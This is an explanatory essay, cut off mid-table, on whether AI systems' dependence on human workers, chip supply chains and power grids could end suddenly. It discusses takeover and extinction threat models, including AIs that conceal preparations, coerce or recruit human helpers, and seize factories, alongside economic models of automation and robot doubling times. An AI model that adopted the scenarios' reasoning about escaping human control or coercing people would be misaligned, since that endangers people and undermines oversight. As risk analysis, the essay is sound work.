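# Whether AI's dependence on humans could end abruptly

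## What AI systems need people for

An AI system is a computer program, and the large ones run on thousands of specialised chips in data centres, warehouse-sized buildings that supply the chips with power and cooling. People mine the materials for the chips, make the chips, build the data centres and run the power stations. AI systems depend on people in the sense that they would stop running, sooner or later, if people stopped doing this work.

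Some researchers fear that future AI systems, far more capable than today's, will pursue goals nobody intended and come into conflict with humanity. Even a hostile system would have a practical reason to keep people alive for as long as it needed them. How reassuring this is depends on how that need would end and whether anyone would see the end coming.

### The work behind a running system

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the long-run effects of AI, points out that data centres draw electricity from a grid whose power plants have human operators, and that other people make replacements for the countless parts of the grid that can break. Building data centres also takes skilled trades. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists electricians, pipefitters, welders and heating and cooling technicians, and describes labour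 as no less binding a constraint on AI's growth than chips or power. The main American electricians' union wants to bring more than 100,000 new workers into the trade.

Most AI computing happens on graphics processing units, or GPUs, which wear out after some years. Heninger calls their supply chain one of the most complicated ever created. Globaia's *AI Chain*, an online map of the industry from raw materials to finished services, shows 109 stages in 15 countries. At 32 of these stages, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. Robots do some of the work, but people build and repair the robots.

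Some of what people contribute is knowledge that nobody has written down. Engineers in chipmaking hold a great deal of this tacit knowledge and pass it on through apprenticeship and experience. Heninger notes that other organisations have found it hard to copy. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, discussed the problem with Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), a published conversation. He imagined that every employee in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings prevent a particular fault in a particular machine. Cotra gave two reasons why AI systems might be able to acquire this knowledge, though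 neither her view nor Lee's has been tested. Companies can profit by training AI systems on exactly this work, and a generally able system could recover the rest from textbooks and trial and error, though it would do the work badly at first.

No one has counted the people who sustain today's AI systems. Cotra guesses that there are tens of millions, and Lee did not dispute this. Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain and find out how many people could die today without any effect on the AIs.

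### Why killing everyone could doom the AI

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, compared losing a conflict with a very capable AI to everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. Heninger argued that an AI that killed everyone in a society like the present one would destroy the system that kept it running, because the power grid would lose its operators and the chip plants their engineers. "Murdering all humans is suicide for the TAI," Heninger wrote, where TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society.

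The argument assumes an AI with goals that reach far into the future, which it can pursue only if it survives. Its survival depends on a supply chain that people operate, so it has reason to leave people alive until it can run that chain itself and has good grounds for believing that it can.

Heninger grants that a sufficiently intelligent system might work out how to make chips and run power stations, but thinks it would have to practise first, since otherwise it would be risking its future on skills it had never tried. Robot hands as good as human ones would reduce that risk but not remove it, since most people have capable hands and still find a skilled trade hard to learn. He adds that people could detect practice on that scale more easily than a concealed motive. The AI might instead enslave or persuade the workers it needed, and learn from them in the meantime. It would then need the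 cooperation of all the relevant people across the world, which Heninger considers much harder than winning over a chosen few.

The premise about long-term goals is the one most open to doubt. An AI without such goals might not care whether it outlived its victims. Heninger replies that it would also have less reason to kill them, because the usual explanation for why an AI would seize power is that power helps with almost any long-term goal. He concedes that humans sometimes commit murder-suicide and that an AI could do the same. A reader of the essay's copy on the forum LessWrong, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, described a more accidental version, closer to a nuclear meltdown than to a nuclear war. An AI seizes computing power, communications and electricity without thinking through the consequences, causes a catastrophe, and later finds nobody available to do the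 maintenance it needs. Its dependence on people does not deter it because it has not noticed that dependence before acting.

Other readers thought Heninger had missed the point of Yudkowsky's scenario. One objected that an AI able to kill everyone at once would presumably have made itself independent of humans first, and would hardly overlook such an obvious danger to itself. A commenter on the AI Impacts copy agreed that a power-seeking AI would need living people for some time, but said the interesting question was how long. That seems right. Heninger gives a good reason to expect a patient, calculating AI to become independent before it kills everyone, but he does not show that becoming independent would take long.

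The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, came to the same requirement from another direction. Michael Vermeer, who led its 2025 study of AI and human extinction, described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tested it against nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate. They concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

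- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability, in the study's wording as The Sociable gives it, to "survive and operate without human maintainers".

The team judged that an AI lacking any of these four would fail, but thought it plausible that somebody could build an AI with all of them, perhaps without meaning to.

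The AI would have to do without human maintainers because killing everybody is so hard. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive. Communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to keep finding them while the society that had supported it collapsed. Vermeer's AI could therefore run down before it finished, unlike Heninger's, which stops working after it has won. But Vermeer's AI needs to keep running only until the last survivors are dead, which is much easier than running forever.

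AI's dependence on people also protects them better against extinction than against an AI takeover. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and firmly control it while still relying on people for key physical tasks. Yamakawa (2024) suggests in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* that while AI systems need human labour, people can use it to secure a mutually beneficial relationship, and might deliberately delay AI's independence to keep that leverage. He warns that the delay could itself harden the conflict between people and AI. People also have this leverage only if they are free to refuse the work.

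### Running, repairing and reproducing

"Doing without people" could mean doing so briefly or forever, so the end point needs a definition. Cotra's January 2026 essay *Self-sufficient AI* defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power supply and robots that support them, that could keep making more copies of itself until it reached hard physical limits, even if every human suddenly died.

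The definition covers what people have installed as well as what AI could do in principle. An AI that could run power stations through robots does not meet it if the robots are not there and human crews still do the work. Cotra counts this as an advantage, because she expects companies to automate their own production as soon as they can. Forecasts of when AI will meet the definition differ widely. Cotra gives a better-than-even chance within ten years, while Lee's median is fifty years.

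An AI population that fell well short of that standard might still run for a while. The power stays on and the chips keep working, but nothing that breaks gets replaced, so the population shrinks as its equipment fails. This could be enough for an AI in Vermeer's scenarios if the killing went quickly.

Repair is harder. Cotra compares it to a living body's fight against entropy, since robots would have to maintain the power lines, cooling and buildings, and eventually replace them. Yamakawa lists self-repair separately from supplying spare parts and manufacturing hardware. This distinction is useful because a robot that can replace a failed pump can keep a data centre running only while there are new pumps in stock.

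To reproduce indefinitely, the AIs would need the whole industrial chain. For a time they could run more copies on the same chips by making their software more efficient, but Cotra expects those gains to run out. After that they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, and build new facilities and power sources for the finished chips. Over longer periods they would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials and protect themselves against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

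An AI population could pass the break before it reaches this last stage, because the break is the moment from which it could lose all human help and still become self-sufficient. Suppose the chips and power equipment on hand would last six years without people, and the robots on hand would need four years to build and learn everything still missing. These AIs are past the break, although they cannot yet make a single chip. If the missing work would take eight years, they are not past it and would not survive the loss of humanity. One of Heninger's LessWrong critics suggested that an AI might be in the first position, controlling enough automated industry to have years to learn how to repair and expand it.

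AI systems could stop depending on people without any visible change. Every power station and chip plant might still have its full human staff on the day it happens. Factories may not empty of workers until years later, so anyone watching for that could notice the change too late.

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who writes forecasts of AI, describes a "point of no return", the day people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. It could be the day a hostile AI builds swarms of tiny machines, but he thinks it will probably come much earlier, perhaps when the AI is deployed or finishes training, or even years before that. People might lose control to an AI that still needs their labour, or they might still be able to shut down an AI that could manage without them if left alone.

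An AI that forces people to tend its machines still depends on them, and has not passed the break if it would fail without them. But the number of people it needs matters a great deal. Cotra asked Lee about an AI population that got by with a thousand unskilled workers, who would wear cameras and earpieces and follow the AI's instructions. Lee thought the true figure would be far higher, perhaps tens of millions. Cotra's concern is that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could provide all the human help an AI needed.

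### What "abrupt" can mean

People who say that AI's dependence on humans could end abruptly do not all mean the same thing. Some mean a jump, in which AI systems go from needing people to not needing them with no intermediate stages, as they might if they invented a radically different way to make things.

Others mean only that the AIs would pass through every stage quickly, in months instead of decades. Kokotajlo expects something like this once AI systems become superintelligent, or far more capable than any human. As the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez summarises his view, they would invest heavily in robotics, convert car factories to make robots, much as governments redirected civilian industry in wartime, and create a robot economy in months. Everyone could see such a mobilisation happening, even if it were very fast.

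AI's dependence on people could also end abruptly after a long build-up, if nobody saw the end coming. Holden Karnofsky describes such a scenario in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. In his scenario, AI systems recruit human allies, who rent servers and buy property for them. The AIs use these sites to run more copies of themselves and to build factories and robots, and the authorities have trouble recognising the danger because the sites officially belong to humans. The preparation might take years, but the public would learn of it all at once.

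Finally, "abrupt" sometimes means irreversible. Kokotajlo says his point of no return will probably be an extended period in which people gradually lose influence over the future, rather than a literal day. Although this loss would be gradual, people could no longer reverse it by the end of that period.

These possibilities can occur in any combination, and evidence about one may not help us much in judging another. For instance, steady, unsurprising progress in robotics would count against a jump, but the progress might still be too fast to react to.

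### Warning time and response time

Under all four meanings, the practical question for the people affected is whether they could act soon enough. Warning time runs from the first sign clear enough to act on until the break. Response time is how long people need to agree on an effective reaction and carry it out. Dependence protects people only if warning time is longer than response time. Two years of warning would be enough if governments needed one year to act, but not if they needed three.

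Karnofsky guesses that people would see some warning signs of an AI takeover, but doubts that those signs would enable them to stop it. He compares a takeover to civil wars and revolutions, which also give some warning, but in which people quickly start fighting once they see a chance to coordinate and win.

Governments can respond faster to a loss of control over AI if they prepare for it. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) argue for comprehensive emergency protocols for cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. Having protocols in place before the first clear sign of loss of control would save governments the months they might otherwise spend deciding who should do what.

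Lee and others who expect a slow change argue that AI systems would have to take over so many kinds of physical work, in so many places, that their dependence on humans would fade visibly over decades. The opposing view is that AI systems could end this dependence faster than people can respond. Such systems might resemble those that Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, describes in The Great Simplification's *TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript* (2025), which think 10,000 times faster than humans and build their own infrastructure and technology. Dependence could end suddenly in three ways: AI systems could seize existing robots and factories, rely on existing hardware while they built what they lacked, or make a leap in manufacturing technology that let them bypass today's supply chain.

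## Why the last few human tasks decide when dependence ends

All three routes have to replace the work that people still do, and how hard that is depends on how the tasks fit together. In most of the industry behind AI systems, an extra programmer can't make up for a missing electrician. A data centre with excellent chips but no cooling has to shut down within minutes, however many chips it has. If one kind of work could make up for another, AI systems could do without their human workers one by one and lose only a little output each time.

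### Weakest-link production

The simplest description of such an industry is a minimum rule. Suppose a company has enough power for 100 servers, enough cooling for 80 and enough chips for five. It can run five servers, the smallest of the three numbers. Doubling the power wouldn't let it run any more, but chips for a sixth server would. If the chips run out, it can't run any servers.

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer described a version in which the quality of the work matters as well as the amount. His model is named after the O-rings, the rubber seals on the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after record cold made the seals brittle and they leaked (Conversable Economist, *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). In the model, the qualities of the separate tasks multiply, so if a product takes n tasks and each goes right with probability q, the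 chance that they all go right is qⁿ. With 100 tasks, that chance is about 37 per cent if each task is 99 per cent reliable, and about 90 per cent if each is 99.9 per cent reliable. Robots only slightly worse than people at each task could therefore usually fail at the whole job, then become useful after an improvement that would look trivial in a test of any single task.

Economists usually allow for some substitution between tasks. The standard way to do so is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution, or CES, formula:

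Y = (Y₁^ρ + Y₂^ρ + … + Yₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is total output, Y₁ to Yₙ are the outputs of the individual tasks, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so a task with enormous output contributes a term close to zero. If machines became infinitely good at every task but one, total output would therefore equal the output of that one task. A task with almost no output contributes an enormous term, which brings total output close to zero. As σ approaches 0, the formula approaches the minimum rule.

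In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model the American economy with this formula, setting σ at 0.3 in their March draft. They find that if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of all costs, output would rise by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). Software is about 2 per cent of the economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1 per cent. Infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, would raise it by just under a fifth.

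The table below applies the same formula to larger shares. The last column assumes that machines cannot do the remaining tasks at all.

| Share of costs that machines cover | Output while people do the rest | Output once those people stop |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times the starting level | none |
| 90% | 2.7 times | none |
| 99% | 7.2 times | none |
| 99.9% | 19 times | none |
| 100% | no limit | no limit |

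Weak links, the tasks that machines cannot do, delay the end of AI's dependence on humans because they hold back everything else, including the building of more machines. They also make that end a threshold, since the dependence lasts until machines can do the last essential tasks. An economy with 99 per cent automation might produce seven times as much as before and still be unable to continue without its remaining workers.

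The formula also makes a fall in productivity at a task matter more than an equal rise. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, reports that in Jones and Tonetti's model, a tenfold rise in productivity at tasks worth 1 per cent of the economy adds less than 1 per cent to output, while a tenfold fall at the same tasks cuts output by 68 per cent. The 68 per cent figure corresponds to a σ of 0.2. At 0.3, the loss would be about 39 per cent. Either way, a group of workers can be essential to production even if their work looks minor in the national accounts.

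### How long the last tasks might take

In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Machines improve faster than people, by an estimated 3.6 percentage points a year in American private business, so they become cheaper for more and more tasks. The extra output pays for research that yields better machines, and these take over more tasks, including research tasks. This loop speeds up growth, but the tasks left to people hold it back because people improve by about half a per cent a year.

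To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in an industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one at different dates, a measurement they call "heroic". By their estimate, machines did 33 per cent of tasks in 1950, 55 per cent in 1975, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023. At the start of their simulation, the share left to people shrinks by 1.7 per cent a year, and at that pace it would halve in about forty years.

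Jones and Tonetti project small gains, and their figures have changed with each draft. In January 2026 they projected that output would be 4 per cent higher by 2040, and 19 per cent higher by 2060, than if growth had stayed constant. Their March draft lowered the 2060 figure to 13 per cent, and Jones (2026) put it at about 15 per cent in his May slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. The paper kept its subtitle, *How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion*, when the National Bureau of Economic Research issued it in November.

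Those figures are for an economy in which AI continues the pattern of past automation. Jones and Tonetti also simulate one in which all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. In the March draft, growth in this case approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is an artefact of the mathematics, but the simulation shows how strongly growth depends on those last tasks.

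We cannot tell from the history of automation whether such tasks exist. A human share of tasks that shrinks by a steady percentage never reaches zero, so Jones and Tonetti had to choose what eventually happens to it. They simulated three possibilities: machines eventually take over every task, people keep 3 per cent of tasks forever, or the human share keeps shrinking towards zero without reaching it. These outcomes differ in whether AI could ever do without people, yet in the slower simulation their paths for income per person are "indistinguishable for the next 75 years". Someone who watched only total output over that period could not tell which outcome was under way. In the faster simulation, the paths separate before 2060.

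Output could also lag far behind what AI can do. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI capabilities are already exploding, but consider annual growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years and suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, also find that dependence would end slowly, using a model in which automation generates data that makes further automation possible. Even when the economy in the model ends up fully automated, the share of tasks that people do shrinks in the long run only as a power law in time, which is slower than a steady percentage decline.

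Jones cites self-driving cars as a real case. Robot cars completed the American military's desert race in 2005, more than twenty years ago. Driving is only one occupation, yet handling the last few situations took most of the time.

Critics of the model doubt that past automation is a good guide to AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that a new idea in Jones and Tonetti's model raises productivity across all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where it is most profitable. The model also does not separately represent AI that improves AI, or digital workers whose numbers grow with investment instead of with the human population. Coey admits that proposing such changes is much easier than building a model with them. The point about bottlenecks still matters here, because an AI population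 trying to become independent would have even more reason than a company to work on the tasks it still needed people for.

Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that the elasticity matters to the argument only while the weak links are human labour. Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by about the end of this decade, and expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. The remaining weak links would then be things like energy. A shortage of energy would slow the growth of an AI population but would not make it depend on people. Bayesian Investor also doubts that an expanding industry needs some of the hardest jobs on Jones and Tonetti's list, such as caring for patients with dementia or playing professional sport.

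The objection is logically sound, but the date depends on a guess that AI's rapid progress at cognitive tasks will carry over to physical ones. If it does, a single kind of machine could remove many weak links at about the same time. Jones and Tonetti's historical data offer little evidence about that case because they come mostly from specialised machines that each took over a few tasks.

### Tasks that change hands together

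Even without a general-purpose robot, firms may automate tasks in groups. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of necessary steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. AI can also do several steps in a row, a "chain", with a person checking only the final output. Adding a step to a chain requires no extra check, but it lowers the chance that the whole chain succeeds. A firm may therefore give AI a step that a person would do better, because handing the work to a person and back would cost more.

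A made-up example shows how this produces a jump. Suppose a job has ten steps, each of which takes a person an hour. AI can do several steps in a row as a chain, and a person then takes two hours to check the output, however long the chain is. If the check finds a mistake, the AI repeats the whole chain and the person checks it again. When the AI gets each step right 83 per cent of the time, no chain saves any time, so the firm leaves all ten steps to people. At 84 per cent, two chains of five steps take the least human time. An improvement of one percentage point therefore moves people from doing every step to only checking the output of two chains. Expected human time falls only from 10 hours to about 9.6, so a manager who tracked only productivity would hardly notice the switch.

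Demirer and colleagues describe the same pattern in general terms, writing that the best arrangement "shifts abruptly" when AI quality crosses a threshold. They also looked for evidence of chaining in current work by combining records of how people use Anthropic's models with ordered lists of job tasks. AI does adjacent steps far more often than chance would produce, and it is more likely to do a given step when it also does the neighbouring ones. The data support the idea of chains but do not show an abrupt shift. They also cover only tasks for which people use a language model. A failed chain of physical steps might ruin materials or damage a machine, so firms would probably demand much higher reliability before letting one run unchecked.

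Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, find a similar lumpiness for a different reason. When a machine takes over one of a worker's tasks, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. Automating one task therefore changes the value of automating the next, and a firm may do best to adopt several machines together even if they have improved smoothly.

The same mechanism can raise workers' incomes while automation is still partial, because the tasks left to them become more valuable. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, workers' share of income eventually approaches 100 per cent if people keep a small set of essential tasks forever. High wages would show that an economy still needed its workers, but not how close it was to managing without them. They might even speed up full automation, since firms have more reason to replace expensive workers.

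In both of these theories, people remain part of the process. In Demirer and colleagues' theory, every chain ends with a person. Their work makes it plausible that large blocks of human tasks could disappear suddenly, but a person might still be needed for the last check or repair for a long time.

### A distant mine and an empty chip plant

Timothy Lee's examples of last tasks suggest two reasons why a task might remain with humans. One example is the worker at a distant mine, whose job might survive simply because it is awkward to automate and inexpensive to leave to people. If no more workers were available, AI systems with capable robots could send some there, and the main obstacle would be a shortage of spare robots.

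Lee's other example, the semiconductor industry whose staff have all vanished, is harder because what's missing is tacit knowledge. Small pieces of know-how can matter so much in chipmaking because of the O-ring arithmetic. An advanced chip goes through about a thousand processing steps. If each step succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time, about 37 per cent of chips would survive all of them. At 99 per cent, about four in every 100,000 would. A newcomer might reach 99 per cent with textbooks, but perhaps only experience would get them to 99.9 per cent.

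Cotra's two routes to this knowledge, commercial training and trial and error, both take time. A wafer can spend months in an advanced plant, so even an AI that thinks thousands of times faster than an engineer would still have to wait for the result of an experiment. It could run many experiments in parallel and record far more about each one than people do, which would help, but nobody knows how much.

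Training before the break matters more. An AI that spent several years advising engineers, reading their machine logs and watching repairs could absorb much of what they know while they all kept their jobs, so the plant would look as dependent on people as before. This transfer may not happen, because companies guard their manufacturing secrets and workers may not want to train their replacements. If it does, it could remove the decades of delay that Lee expects.

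### Closure

Engineers faced the problem of the last few parts long before economists applied it to AI. In 1980 a NASA summer study, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, sketched a 100-ton factory that would land on the Moon, mine the soil and build copies of itself. The central difficulty was closure, the share of its own needs that the factory could supply. The study distinguished closure in matter (can the factory make every part?), energy (can it power the work?) and information (can it direct the work without outside control?).

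Earlier research on manufacturing in space had suggested that a system could reach 90 to 96 per cent closure in matter. The study used the term "vitamin parts" for the remainder, which Earth would have to send. These are light but hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. This arrangement makes sense for a lunar factory, because small, light parts are the cheapest to ship. An AI population without people would have nobody to send these parts, including the microelectronics it runs on.

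A stockpile can make up for incomplete closure for a while. Suppose each copy of the factory weighs 100 tons and the stockpile holds 40 tons of vitamin parts, in the right proportions. At 90 per cent closure, the stockpile is enough for four copies. At 96 per cent it is enough for ten, at 99 per cent for 40 and at 99.9 per cent for 400. None of these systems is self-sufficient, but the last few percentage points of closure greatly extend how long a system can keep going, and therefore how long it has to learn to make the missing parts.

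### Two ways to measure dependence

One natural measure of dependence is the number of people AI systems need, which Cotra guesses is in the tens of millions today. That number could fall gradually to thousands and then to hundreds. It indicates how much bargaining power people have and how easily an AI could coerce or recruit the workers it needs. Another measure is whether the AIs would survive without any people. The answer would stay "no" throughout that decline and change to "yes" only when they no longer needed anyone.

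The number of tasks that still need people is a poor guide to when AI's dependence on them ends, because some tasks can be left undone for longer than others. For each task that only people can do, one can compare how long the AIs could manage without it and how long they would need to learn it. If there is any such task they could not learn in time, they still depend on people. If the power grid would fail within days without its human operators, AI systems must be able to run it before they lose those operators. If their chips would last for years, they can start learning to make new ones afterwards.

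An AI population that still needed every chip engineer in the world might therefore be past the break, while one that needed only a few hundred grid operators might not be. The comparison still overestimates the AIs if it treats each task separately, because the same robots cannot repair power lines and practise chipmaking at the same time.

### Surviving without making a profit

Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which firms minimise costs. A task counts as automated when a machine does it more cheaply than a person, so people may keep doing work that machines could do at a higher cost. An AI population trying to survive would not care about that difference in cost if it had machines and energy to spare.

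In the simulation of Jones and Tonetti's model where machines eventually take over every task, machines have some ability at every task from the first day, and firms employ people only because people are cheaper. In the simulation with permanent human tasks, machines can never do those tasks at any price. Yet in the slower case, total output looks the same in both simulations for 75 years. Jones and Tonetti chose the equation for convenience, so this isn't evidence about real machines, but it does show that the share of work already automated could badly understate what machines would be able to do in an emergency.

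A system that only had to survive could also do without much of the economy. It would need electricians to rewire buildings, but not kindergarten teachers. It could make simpler chips, or accept a chip plant that threw away most of its output. The O-ring arithmetic is less of an obstacle when failed products can be discarded, because a plant in which only 37 per cent of chips work still supplies some usable ones.

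However, a machine that can do a task badly is of little use for survival if the machine wears out faster than the AI population can replace it. Jones and Tonetti assume that 5 per cent of the economy's equipment wears out each year, and an AI population would have to replace its losses despite its poor productivity. It would also lose the specialist suppliers that a world economy supports, and would have to handle rare faults whose repair no company had automated because a technician could always fix them.

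People can also take over when automation fails. Neely reports that Delta's automated system for calculating the weight and balance of aircraft broke down on the Sunday before Thanksgiving in 2026. More than 1,000 flights were late, but crews kept working with manual methods. An AI population without people would need robots that could improvise like this in situations its designers had not foreseen. Jones makes a related point about the risks of AI, that damage to one link can do great harm when a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. The same would be true of the AIs' own supply chain.

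The limits that slow a profitable economy therefore don't reliably show when AI could survive alone. High costs and low yields matter a great deal to a company, but an AI population with time and equipment to spare might tolerate them. Missing skills, rapid wear and unfamiliar breakdowns would still be fatal. Most of these problems take physical work to fix, so the number and ability of the available robots matter more than the rate of economic growth.

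## How fast robots could replace the workers AI depends on

The most familiar way AI systems could stop needing people is for companies to openly build and sell robots. Each year the robots would take over more of the work in mines, factories and power stations, until nobody has to do any of it. How fast this happens depends on when robots become good enough to do the work and how fast they can multiply after that.

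### From directed workers to robot factories

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages in which AI could transform physical industry. They call the piece a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. It monitors them through the cameras and microphones on phones or other devices they carry, advises them as they work and reorganises whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would make individual workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, bringing both close to today's best workers and firms. The manual workforce might also double as people who had lost desk jobs to AI joined it. Multiplying the three gains gives a factor of 12, which they round down to 10.

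Physical output could therefore grow tenfold while AI systems still depended completely on people. More people would be doing physical work for them than before. But this stage would also help end that dependence, because the recordings AI uses to direct an electrician could later help train a robot electrician.

In the second stage, robots replace these workers, gradually at first, until robots can make more robots without human help. Davidson and Hadshar envision a network of factories in which machines make parts for other machines, and which can copy itself only as a whole. Such a network would need to make all of its own parts, known as complete closure, or have a large store of the parts it could not make. Many of the early robots would probably be humanoid, because people designed most existing equipment for human bodies.

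The third stage is nanotechnology, in which much smaller machines might double in days or weeks. AI systems could stop depending on people well before then, at the end of the second stage.

### Two estimates of the first doubling

The number of robots in the world last doubled over six years. But people built those robots and used most of them for other work, so we can infer little from this about how fast robots could build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar therefore ask how fast the number of robots could double with today's physical technology if AI could control them as well as people control their own bodies.

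One of their estimates is based on American factories. In 2022, American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using buildings and equipment worth $5.4 trillion. (The note gives these figures in billions, but this doesn't affect the ratio.) If those factories made only more factories and equipment, they would take 5.4 ÷ 2.6, or about 2.1 years, to produce as much as they started with. This assumes that the new equipment stands idle until the whole set is finished. If every machine went to work at once, the doubling would take about 17 months.

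Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year figure. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the calculation leaves out the cost of labour, but they expect factories that run day and night to make up for this. They also think highly capable AI managers could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, which brings it to a year or less. This last adjustment has the largest effect and the least evidence. Without it, the estimate stays at about two years.

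The factory estimate also covers only manufacturing, although factories need mines, power stations and railways to supply them. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, accounts for these suppliers with input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse's July 2026 interview with him for Forethought, he gets a doubling time of roughly a year if labour is free, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. Free labour is a large assumption, because it means that machines can already do every job. The person who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum liked the analysis but thought it showed only that such growth was possible, with very little evidence of how likely it was.

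Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot running around the clock would work three times as many hours, and under expert AI control it might do twice as much per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

That is too fast, because the $100,000 includes only a small charge for the use of a factory that will last for many years. A robot population that doubles quickly has to build new factories just as quickly, and must pay for them in full before the next doubling. Suppose $30,000 of the robot's cost is its share of a factory, which the owner pays off over ten years. If the robots double in T years, they have only T years to cover what the owner would have spread over ten, so this part of the cost rises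 to $30,000 × 10/T. The robots break even when

240,000 × T = 70,000 + 300,000/T

which gives a T of about 1.3 years, or 15 months. Even if the factory accounted for the whole $100,000, the answer would be only about two years.

A five-month doubling would also require new factories to be built within weeks, but a factory takes one to two years to build. With both corrections, Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of one to two years. They then halve this, assuming AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay might make up half the cost of a robot. The result is again about a year or less, though they trust this method less than the factory estimate.

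The payback estimate depends heavily on how much work a robot does. If a robot did only as much in a year as one ordinary worker, the same equation would give nearly four years. The main text of Davidson and Hadshar's note puts the first doubling at around a year, while the appendix ends with "a few years". They also point out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years when demand was high. One year is therefore a reasonable guess for a world with excellent robots and excellent AI managers, but two or three years would not be surprising.

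### Why later doublings would be shorter

Manufacturing costs usually fall as factories make more of a product. If a robot takes half as much labour and equipment to build, the same number of robots can build twice as many new ones in a year, so the growth rate doubles.

Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy data on how quickly the cost of making robots falls as production grows, so they looked at other industries. Hardware makers have halved their costs after 1 to 2.5 doublings of production. The economy as a whole needs about three doublings, and some energy and chemical industries need ten. Computer chips needed only a fifth of a doubling, but they are a famous exception. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

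This makes a large difference over many doublings. If the first doubling takes a year and costs never fall, ten doublings take ten years. They take just under six years if costs halve every five doublings, 4.4 years if costs halve every three, and two years if costs halve with each doubling.

These figures assume that everything the robots need becomes cheaper at the same rate. Davidson and Hadshar warn that a single type of factory, machine or infrastructure whose costs fall more slowly could hold back all the rest. Neither they nor Binder expect raw materials to be the limit. Binder also thinks that infrastructure in a fast-growing economy would be cheap and disposable, presumably because a power station built to last fifty years is poor value when the economy will be many times larger in ten. That would lower the cost of new factories, and this cost is the main reason the payback estimate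 rises above five months.

### The robots of 2026

Counts of humanoid robot shipments differ. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000 in the first half of the year and projects more than 50,000 for the full year. The firm's count had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), so the projection looks about right. IDC, another research firm, counted nearly 25,000 in the first half, as Koetsier (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*. The highest figure comes from a Chinese industry body, which found that China alone had shipped more than 40,000 in those six months, according to Tao and Zhang (2026) in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*.

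The manufacturers' own totals fit the lower counts better. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026) reports that Unitree had built about 18,000 two-legged humanoids in total by August. Its larger rival, AgiBot, had built 20,000 by September. Counterpoint attributes about three-quarters of shipments in the first half of the year to these two companies.

Suppose we start with 50,000 robots, roughly one year's production, and each can do a human worker's job. Ten doublings would bring the total to about 50 million. The table shows how long that would take.

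| Doubling time | Time from 50,000 robots to 50 million |
|---|---|
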